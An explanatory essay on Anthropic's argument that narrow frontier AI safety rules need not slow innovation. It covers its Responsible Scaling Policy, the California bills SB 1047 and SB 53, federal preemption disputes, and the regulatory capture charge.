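# Anthropic's argument that targeted AI safety regulation need not slow innovation

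## What Anthropic argued in October 2024

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude language models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left the rival developer OpenAI with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020 to start the company. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. They also believed that useful safety research needs access to the most capable systems, which is why the company builds the technology it warns about.

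On 31 October 2024, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on its website, urging governments to adopt narrow rules for the most powerful AI models within eighteen months. The post's central claim is that such rules can cut the risk of catastrophe and leave most of AI's scientific and commercial promise intact. About a month earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Anthropic had come to regard the bill as good on balance.

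A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually identify such models by a FLOP threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies (10^26 in SB 1047). In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that producing frontier systems costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms do it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties or very large damage, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over the system. Targeted regulation means rules limited to these risks and to the largest developers, so the proposal did not cover deepfakes or child safety.

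### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Much of the post's reasoning draws on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is a safety framework, a developer's written plan for testing models and adding safeguards as the models grow more capable. Anthropic adopted the first version in September 2023 and a heavily revised one on 15 October 2024, two weeks before the post.

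The policy exists because developers can't predict which skills a model will pick up or when, even though they can predict that more computing power will make it better in general. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a dangerous power nobody had designed. Anthropic's solution was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the company will not deploy it or train stronger ones until matching safeguards are in place.

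Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contains two capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crosses the second if it can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI development.

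Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. The model qualifies if "effective compute" (a measure that combines training computation with better algorithms) has risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have built up. If neither has happened, testing normally stops there. Otherwise, staff map out who might misuse the model and how. They also test a version without safety training, on the assumption that attackers may get round the safeguards or steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They then forecast how far the scores will rise before the next round of testing. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is well below a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it.

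A model that crosses a threshold must meet the requirements of a higher "AI Safety Level" (ASL), a name borrowed from laboratory biosafety levels. All of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 in October 2024. ASL-3 requires deployment safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that keeps out criminals, terrorists and most other thieves, except state teams that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on that security. If the safeguards are late, the company must put equally strong temporary measures in place, withdraw the model, or pause the training of comparable ones. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions and report them to the board.

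Anthropic meant the policy to change as the company learned. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) disclosed several lapses from the policy's first year, including a set of evaluations that staff finished three days late. Anthropic judged the lapses harmless and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking. It lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

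### The premises and the evidence for them

Anthropic wrote the post as an essay with questions and answers, but its case comes apart fairly cleanly into six premises:

1. Serious cyber and biological risks from frontier models are near.
2. Outsiders cannot verify whether a company keeps its voluntary safety promises.
3. The RSP shows that a company can apply safeguards and still compete.
4. Tests quickly clear models that are not dangerous, so the burden falls on few developers.
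5. Delay invites hasty and badly made rules.
6. Safety research and security work also help innovation.

If all six hold, governments have good reason to turn something like the RSP into law, and to do it soon.

Anthropic relied mainly on two benchmarks to argue that the risks were near. On SWE-bench, a set of real-world programming problems, the best score it cited rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, scores rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, compared with 81.2% for human experts. These figures are now out of date. By June 2026, according to Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies and had made similar gains in biology and physics.

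Neither benchmark measures danger, and Anthropic conceded that a frontier model gave a would-be weapon maker only a small advantage over existing software and the internet. Its case for urgency was therefore an extrapolation, supported by its internal testing and the UK AI Safety Institute's finding that some models answered science questions as well as PhD holders. In 2023 Anthropic had warned of real risks in both fields within two to three years. That forecast was about right for cyberattacks, if one accepts Amodei's judgement in 2026 that the risk had arrived, but he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

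The point about verification is the simplest and probably the strongest. In 2024 the public could not check whether a developer followed its own framework or what its tests had found. The public learned of the lapses in Anthropic's first year under the RSP because Anthropic reported them, and under that policy the company's own chief executive helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

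Anthropic based its confidence that safeguards are compatible with competing on one year of experience, during which the expensive part of its policy never came into force. Every model was still at ASL-2, a standard that the company itself equated with current industry practice. Anthropic (2026) later reported that it had applied ASL-3 safeguards from May 2025 at reasonable cost, but warned that the same might not be true of higher levels.

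Quick tests keep the burden off most developers. A model that plainly lacks dangerous skills faces no further delay, and few firms can afford to train one that has them. This reasoning still works for smaller developers, but it has become much weaker for those at the frontier, because a quick test can show that a model lacks dangerous skills only if the model fails it. Anthropic acknowledged that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

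Anthropic warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation" that would hamper progress and fail to prevent harm, though it gave no historical example. Amodei has since raised the opposite worry, that a law written early could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real danger, because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew quite what form the risks would take. Together, the two worries favour early rules that are light and easy to change, which is roughly what the post proposed.

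### What the post claims about innovation

The post opens by promising "the best of both worlds" but later makes a more modest claim. Anthropic wrote that it was "unrealistic that regulation would impose literally zero burden" on innovation. It said the aim should be to greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe while keeping the cost of compliance "small and manageable".

This is a weaker claim than saying there is no trade-off, and it states a goal rather than an estimate. Anthropic did not quantify the staff, money or months of delay its rules would require, or the risk they would remove. Compliance cost is also a slightly odd measure, because it fits testing and paperwork better than a postponed release or a paused training run, both of which the RSP provides for. The burden stays small only if the safeguards are ready by the time a model needs them. Anthropic expected that they would be,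 and wrote in the 2024 policy that the harsher restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

In one place the company went further and suggested that safety requirements "could actually speed up progress if implemented carefully". As evidence, it cited its repeated experience that safety research had unexpected benefits for AI science in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, offers some support for this, since it began as safety work in Anthropic's view and also generates economic value. But Anthropic had noted in 2023 that such techniques need not be commercially useful. These benefits also came from research that developers chose to do, and a legal duty to publish test results might not have the same effect. The argument from security is stronger, because measures that stop thieves from copying a model also protect the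 company's trade secrets, whether the company or a regulator orders them.

### The three requirements

Anthropic asked that any law meet three conditions and said it was flexible about the rest. First, for transparency, developers should publish RSP-like policies and an evaluation of the risks of each new generation of models, with some mechanism to verify what they publish. Second, because a company could meet that requirement with a very weak plan, the law should also give developers an incentive to make their plans effective. For instance, regulators might name the threats that a plan must address, under some standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to the company. Third, the rules should be simple and focused, because needless burdens would discredit the whole cause of preventing catastrophe.

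Anthropic also wanted the rules to be flexible. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 89 Trump Card*, an instalment of his weekly AI newsletter, welcomed the post but objected that the only way he knew to make a law flexible was to give its enforcers discretion, which Anthropic had previously seemed not to want. The objection matters for the claim that regulation would cost little, because a developer cannot easily budget for an official's judgement.

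The best reply is that the law can leave the flexibility to the developer. It requires a published plan, but the company chooses its tests and safeguards and updates them as the science improves. The official checks only that the plan exists and that the company follows it. This seems to work for transparency, but it works less well for the requirement that plans be effective, because someone other than the company must then decide when a plan is too weak.

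Anthropic argued for regulating models rather than their uses, mainly because companies sell assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT as fully general products. A program that summarises documents could in principle also help to plan an attack, so Anthropic thought it made more sense to regulate the safety measures in the underlying model than to anticipate each use. The base model is also the easiest thing to track, since training it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought that rules on uses would mostly stifle practical applications. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on uses can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, but they doubt that the model is the right target either. They note that OpenAI's o1 improves when it uses more computation to answer a question, which a threshold based on training computation does not count. Anthropic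 had cited o1's score of 77.3% on GPQA as evidence of urgency. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large developer as a whole.

Anthropic argued that the law should neither favour nor disfavour open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify, except where uniform tests show that they pose more or less risk. But Anthropic conceded in a footnote to its 2024 policy that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights to pass the ASL-3 misuse tests, because users can train the safeguards away. A law that copied those tests could therefore keep the most capable models closed without mentioning openness. Mowshowitz thought that if open models are harder to make safe, their developers should have to solve that problem rather than receive an exemption.

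### The race to the top

The proposal reflects Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", in which developers have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Anthropic has used the phrase for three rather different mechanisms.

One is imitation between firms. Anthropic recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. In *Paris AI Summit*, a statement from early 2025, Anthropic welcomed commitments to safety and security plans from more than 16 developers. Imitation leads more firms to adopt plans but does not ensure that the plans are good.

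Government officials would also ask developers for their frameworks, compare them, learn from the better ones, and hold to account any company that is obviously below the standard of its peers. This would give companies some reason to improve their plans, although the better companies' own choices would still set the standard.

Law can instead set a common minimum. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, company frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the California bill, SB 53. Unlike example and comparison, a legal minimum protects a careful firm from a careless rival. The lack of that protection has hurt Anthropic. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that the company had held back its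 first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly to avoid starting a race. He thought the decision had "real commercial consequences".

Some safety advocates found the idea too timid from the start. One commenter on the published text of *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* complained that a race to the top in safety measures still lets companies race to build ever more powerful AI. The commenter wanted Amodei to say that development may have to pause for a long time if companies cannot show that their systems are safe. The October 2024 post does not answer this objection. The rules it proposes would govern a developer's precautions, and would slow development only if those precautions were not ready in time.

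## What makes a rule targeted: SB 1047, SB 53 and the state-law moratorium

A "targeted" law can be one that covers few companies and few risks, or one that requires little of the companies it covers. Anthropic wanted both, and its October 2024 post did not distinguish between them. In practice, a law can meet one definition without meeting the other. SB 1047 was narrow in scope from the start, but Anthropic still found it too burdensome.

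### The two letters on SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers had to write a safety and security protocol (the bill's name for a safety framework) and test well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. If the precautions fell short, the state could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred. Penalties or orders imposed for inadequate precautions before any harm are called pre-harm enforcement.

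On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators made all of its amendments. Its main objection was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and applying it to a product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". Yet the bill would have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance for the industry, though the agency would have had no experience of building frontier models.

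Anthropic proposed abolishing the agency and letting each company decide what went into its protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose defective protocol contributed to the catastrophe would share liability even if a terrorist had carried it out. Anthropic accepted that no court should blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on its machine, but thought AI was different because developers can train a model to refuse.

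Other amendments did narrow the bill's subject matter. Anthropic wanted to delete rules on uniform pricing for computing power and on identity checks for large cloud customers, which it considered unrelated to the bill's purpose or already covered by federal law. It also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident. But the central amendment left the bill covering the same companies and much the same risks. It changed when the state could step in, which affects a rule's strength more than its focus.

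Liability after the event is attractive for innovation because it lets developers look for the cheapest precautions that work. But it is weakest against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Liability for damage worth ten times its assets deters it no more than liability for damage equal to them. Anthropic also saw an advantage in letting sceptics decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", though the harm would fall mostly on other people.

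Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's proposed changes but left out many others. Anthropic (2024) assessed the new version in a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, signed by Amodei, and placed it halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. The new version dropped the Frontier Model Division, and Anthropic considered the compliance burden feasible. It said its worries about innovation were "greatly reduced".

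Anthropic was still concerned that another state body, the Government Operations Agency, could now issue binding requirements for the private auditors who would check compliance, including compliance with a loosely worded duty of "reasonable care". It was also concerned that the attorney general could still ask a court for orders before any harm occurred, and that the cloud rules, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower provisions remained. Anthropic expected these burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously. It said more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had worked out its best practices.

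### The opposition, the veto and Amodei's account

Opponents thought even the amended bill would deter development. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. A developer cannot know in advance how a court will read "reasonable care", so it may delay or withhold a harmless model. Earlier that August, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had raised the related worry that if the original developer must answer for what others do with a model, it might stop releasing models openly, and universities and small companies would lose tools they depend on. This is a serious objection to the idea of a targeted rule, because a law can exempt small companies and still change what larger companies offer them.

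Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic's amendments would not have met either objection, since Anthropic also wanted to regulate large models regardless of their use.

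Amodei gave his own account in a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese translation. He recalls that Anthropic soon concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive, and that all the large companies, which did not yet include Anthropic, loathed the bill. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the text. He drafted alternative designs for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. By his account the effort nearly worked, but those companies decided that the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic would not weaken it further. One investor made threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

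Amodei also blames some safety advocates for unintentionally helping to create the anti-regulation coalition that dominated 2025 and 2026. He thinks they did so by pushing a bill that was too strong and making it a partisan cause on social media.

The two letters back up Amodei's account of Anthropic's amendments and its cautious support. They don't establish how close the other companies came to dropping their opposition, and he was writing to rebut critics who thought Anthropic had been weak. His belief that a lighter bill had better prospects fits what happened next. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a test of company size. That would be hard to explain if SB 1047's focus on large developers had been its decisive flaw, so SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more.

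### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, also by Wiener, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

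A large frontier developer must:

- publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days;
- publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the role of any outside evaluators, by the time it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models, by default every three months;
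- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations inside the company.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report required information, makes false statements, or does not follow its own framework.

*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (October 2025) described SB 53 as written to "exempt any company with an annual gross revenue below $500M". This somewhat overstates the exemption. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report with the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's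 legal analysis, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), also notes that all frontier developers must publish the transparency report.

Amodei is closer to the truth about the burden of SB 53. Its civil penalties apply only to large developers, although employees of a smaller developer can sue over retaliation. Most startups have no obligations under the law, whatever their revenue, because they never train a frontier model.

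Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. It preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and feared that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. Amodei said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* that the precise tests in SB 1047 would soon have gone out of date. He also liked the distinction between large and small companies, because Anthropic did not want to hold back smaller rivals or be "accused of stifling competition". But Anthropic wanted more detail about tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Under the final law, a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

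The law is light partly because of bargaining. An earlier version required outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Amodei later gave a compatible account, saying that Anthropic had contributed a stronger draft and that Wiener had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral.

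### Why SB 53 is a weak test

The visible costs of SB 53 are small. To comply, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, much of which came from practices that Anthropic and other leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. The maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which a developer becomes "large", and less than 1 percent of the cost of a $150 million training run.

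Low costs under such a law, however, are poor evidence that safety regulation in general need not slow innovation. Suppose a developer already spends $20 million a year on testing and reporting, and a new statute requires it to continue. The added cost might be a few lawyers' time, but that wouldn't show what would happen under a statute that required $200 million of testing or a three-month delay before each release. There is also no good comparison group, because most of the leading American developers came under the law on the same day.

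The law may burden developers more in the future, if competition gives them a reason to do less than they do now. Anthropic sees this as a merit, since companies can no longer quietly abandon their commitments. But punishing companies for breaking their own plans also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its RSP, which remains voluntary and can go further than the law requires. Any promises in the RSP that exceed the legal requirements are therefore largely unenforceable, although a false statement about them could still break the law.

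### Three companies and three thresholds

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that defines covered developers differently. It would cover developers that build models with more than 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the California figure, and that have either over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

Three hypothetical companies illustrate the differences. A startup builds products on other firms' models and trains no model using anywhere near 10^25 operations. A mid-sized lab has $200 million in revenue, no large affiliate, and spends less than $1 billion a year on research. It has just completed a $150 million training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. A giant lab exceeds every threshold.

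| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Anthropic's June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Mid-sized lab | Full duties | Basic duties | Exempt |
| Giant lab | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

All three designs spare startups direct duties, so the usual complaint that such laws crush small companies has little force on that point. The designs differ over mid-sized labs, whose models might be as dangerous as those of the largest companies. SB 1047 selected developers by how much they spent on a model. A revenue test selects them mainly by what they can afford, which burdens challengers less but misses a dangerous model from a company that earns little. The alternative test of research spending closes part of that gap, because it covers labs that invest heavily before they have many customers.

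Anthropic's view seems to have changed. In July 2024 it considered RSP-style precautions a reasonable burden for any company able to train a $100 million model. Its 2026 framework would exempt many such companies, perhaps because it requires more of those it covers, including regular independent evaluation.

Small changes in the facts would also change the mid-sized lab's duties. If its training run had used 5 × 10^25 operations, neither California bill would have applied to it. If a large corporation bought the lab, SB 53 would count the parent's revenue and impose the full duties.

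Thresholds can discourage growth, because a company just below one has a reason to stay there. The economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied this in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), using French labour rules that apply to firms with at least 50 employees. When demand in their export markets rose, firms just below the limit increased their patenting less than other firms did. They estimate that the rules act like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4 percent. The loss was mainly in incremental innovation.

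The French result does not apply directly to frontier AI. Thousands of firms have around 50 employees, but very few AI developers are near $500 million in revenue, and hardly any would turn down customers to avoid the paperwork SB 53 requires. A limit on training computation is easier to avoid, because a developer chooses the size of a run in advance and can stay just below the limit. Developers would have more reason to do this if the duties above the limit were heavier.

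### The moratorium and the argument over a patchwork

In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to stop states from making any such rules. According to the magazine Reason, a clause in President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any regulation aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause was a moratorium, a temporary form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

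Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws burdens startups most, because a company with ten employees can't pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules as a large company can. This is a reasonable worry about laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law, which put duties on many businesses, including some outside the AI industry. It is a much weaker objection to laws like SB 53, which exempt nearly all startups.

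Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) agreed that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, a national industry in which the federal government has special expertise. But it found that few states were debating rules on developers, that the proposals mostly concerned transparency, and that no state was about to set national policy by itself. The evidence for a damaging patchwork of state laws was therefore weakest for model development.

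Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* article, which CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* dates to 5 June 2025. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard that would require developers of the most capable models to disclose their risk testing and the precautions they take before each release. Without a federal plan, he wrote, a moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act and no national policy as a backstop" (quoted in the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off*).

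Senate Republicans renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, tied it to new broadband funding, and added exceptions, including one for laws that apply generally and not just to AI. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the measure would have almost eliminated targeted state regulation of AI without replacing it. A state could have kept a broad consumer law that also covered chatbots but not a narrow law about catastrophic risk, which is nearly the opposite of what Anthropic had recommended. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

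In 2025 Anthropic objected to preemption without a federal standard, but it was not defending state power as such. In October 2024 it had called federal legislation the ideal, with state law as a backstop, and had written that "Federal regulation could also serve to pre-empt state regulation". It stated its preference for federal law again when it endorsed SB 53. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), which assesses AI companies' policy work, treats that preference as a departure from an earlier focus on the states, though it predates the endorsement.

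### Preemption after the Senate vote

In November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating preemption language, and supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Such an order cannot by itself repeal a state law, an argument the privacy group EPIC was still making a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

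A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 came closer to Anthropic's terms. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft covers whistleblowers and independent verification organisations. Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for the three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

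By then Anthropic no longer considered a transparency law like the one Amodei offered in 2025 enough to justify preempting state laws. Its June 2026 framework opposes preemption unless the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures Anthropic proposes, and even then would limit preemption to the specific functions that Congress takes over.

Some states went further than California. Amodei credits SB 53 with opening the way for stronger bills in several states, and says Anthropic played a key part in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal that developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

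In December 2026 Amodei wrote that federal law should serve mainly as a floor, with states free to go beyond it. He also conceded that the preemption wording in a leaked Anthropic draft had been too broad. A floor protects stronger state laws, but it gives up much of the uniformity that made federal law attractive to Anthropic in 2024. If states keep adding different audits and deadlines, frontier developers will face a patchwork of rules, and their compliance costs will depend on how much those rules differ.

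## Regulatory capture: the charge and the replies

A rule that imposes little burden overall can still do harm if it mainly protects the companies that already lead. Critics of Anthropic call this regulatory capture and think its proposals would cause it, and some think the company intends it.

### What capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the departure from the public interest must be consistent or repeated, and that the industry must have caused it deliberately. A rule that merely happens to suit a large company does not meet their definition.

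The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler. In his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments can give them subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new entrants and restrictions on substitutes. Butter producers, for instance, want the state to suppress margarine. Producers often win such rules because each gains a lot from them, while each consumer loses too little to organise against them.

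A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost of serving each customer and $3 to a small rival's. If the market price then rises by $2, the large firm makes an extra $1 on every customer it keeps, and it may win some of the rival's customers too. So a company can't answer the charge of capture just by pointing out that the rule would apply to it too.

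The same year, the economist Bruce Yandle described the coalitions behind such rules in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for the day. Politicians can then give the bootleggers what they want while citing the Baptists' reasons. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the bootleggers were AI chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel protected from startups and open-source competition. He thought that bootleggers usually win, and pointed to the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which left the largest banks even larger.

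Amodei may be both Baptist and bootlegger, sincerely fearing a catastrophe and still preferring, among the rules that would reduce the risk, the one that suits his company. Neither his sincerity nor his self-interest settles whether the charge is true. A seat-belt law, for example, saves lives and also profits seat-belt manufacturers. Lawfare took roughly this view of Amodei, noting that he has "significant skin in the game" but advising policymakers to consider his ideas anyway. A better test is whether some other rule would protect the public equally well and burden competitors less.

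In his December 2026 post, which 凤凰网 translated, Amodei recalls reading public choice economics, the study of self-interest in politics, while he was working on SB 1047. He concluded that regulatory capture occurs in some industries but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense.

### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

The public quarrel began on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied to a post on X by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was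 "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

The accusation soon spread beyond social media. A leaked draft executive order, described in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, blamed proponents of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as those in California and Colorado. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

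Krishnan had a point about California, because a frontier developer can't easily train one model for that state and another for the rest of the country. In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark answered that Anthropic preferred a federal standard and backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He argued that simple rules with thresholds would protect startups, and compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He also thought early openness could prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that nuclear power had faced.

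Amodei's statement of 21 October made a similar defence. He cited SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and added that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups, because they were among its most important customers. That is a good argument about startups that build products on Claude, since they increase demand for Anthropic's models, but a weaker one about startups that train rival models. Those startups are closer to the margarine makers in Stigler's example, whose product butter producers want to suppress.

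Sacks's claim about the state laws seems exaggerated, because the Carnegie Endowment found that few states were considering the kind of rules Anthropic promoted. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. If the law had served the leading developers as a group, more of them would presumably have supported it.

A single firm can still gain from regulation when its industry does not. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had maintained its safety practices while growing fast, so the other large companies could too. A law modelled on what Anthropic already does would cost it little and force less careful rivals to spend more. This is how a firm benefits from raising rivals' costs, but it is also how a law stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones, which is a legitimate public purpose. Anthropic's lobbying would look the same under either explanation, and the only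 difference is whether the required precautions are worth having.

### Queues, China and centralised power

By mid-2026 Anthropic wanted the federal government not only to require disclosure but also to be able to block a frontier model that failed independent safety tests. This strengthened the critics' case because, unlike publishing a document, waiting for approval can delay a product.

Sacks, who had left the White House by then, warned in June that an "FDA for AI" could make America lose the race with China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He put the American lead at six to nine months. In July he argued that Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, supported his case. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him as favouring "permissionless innovation" while addressing risks "in a targeted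 way". Anthropic also called its own proposals "targeted", though Sacks clearly did not mean an approval requirement.

In August, David Sacks compared Anthropic's plan to a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for testing and a handicap against China. He also objected to concentrating power over the technology, writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026) reports the exchange and replies to it in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

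A one-month queue need not delay development, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the last one. The developer would lose a month of sales and user feedback, but that is a smaller loss than a month's delay in development, which on Sacks's own estimate would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead. The danger is that one month becomes six, as can happen when an agency has too few qualified testers.

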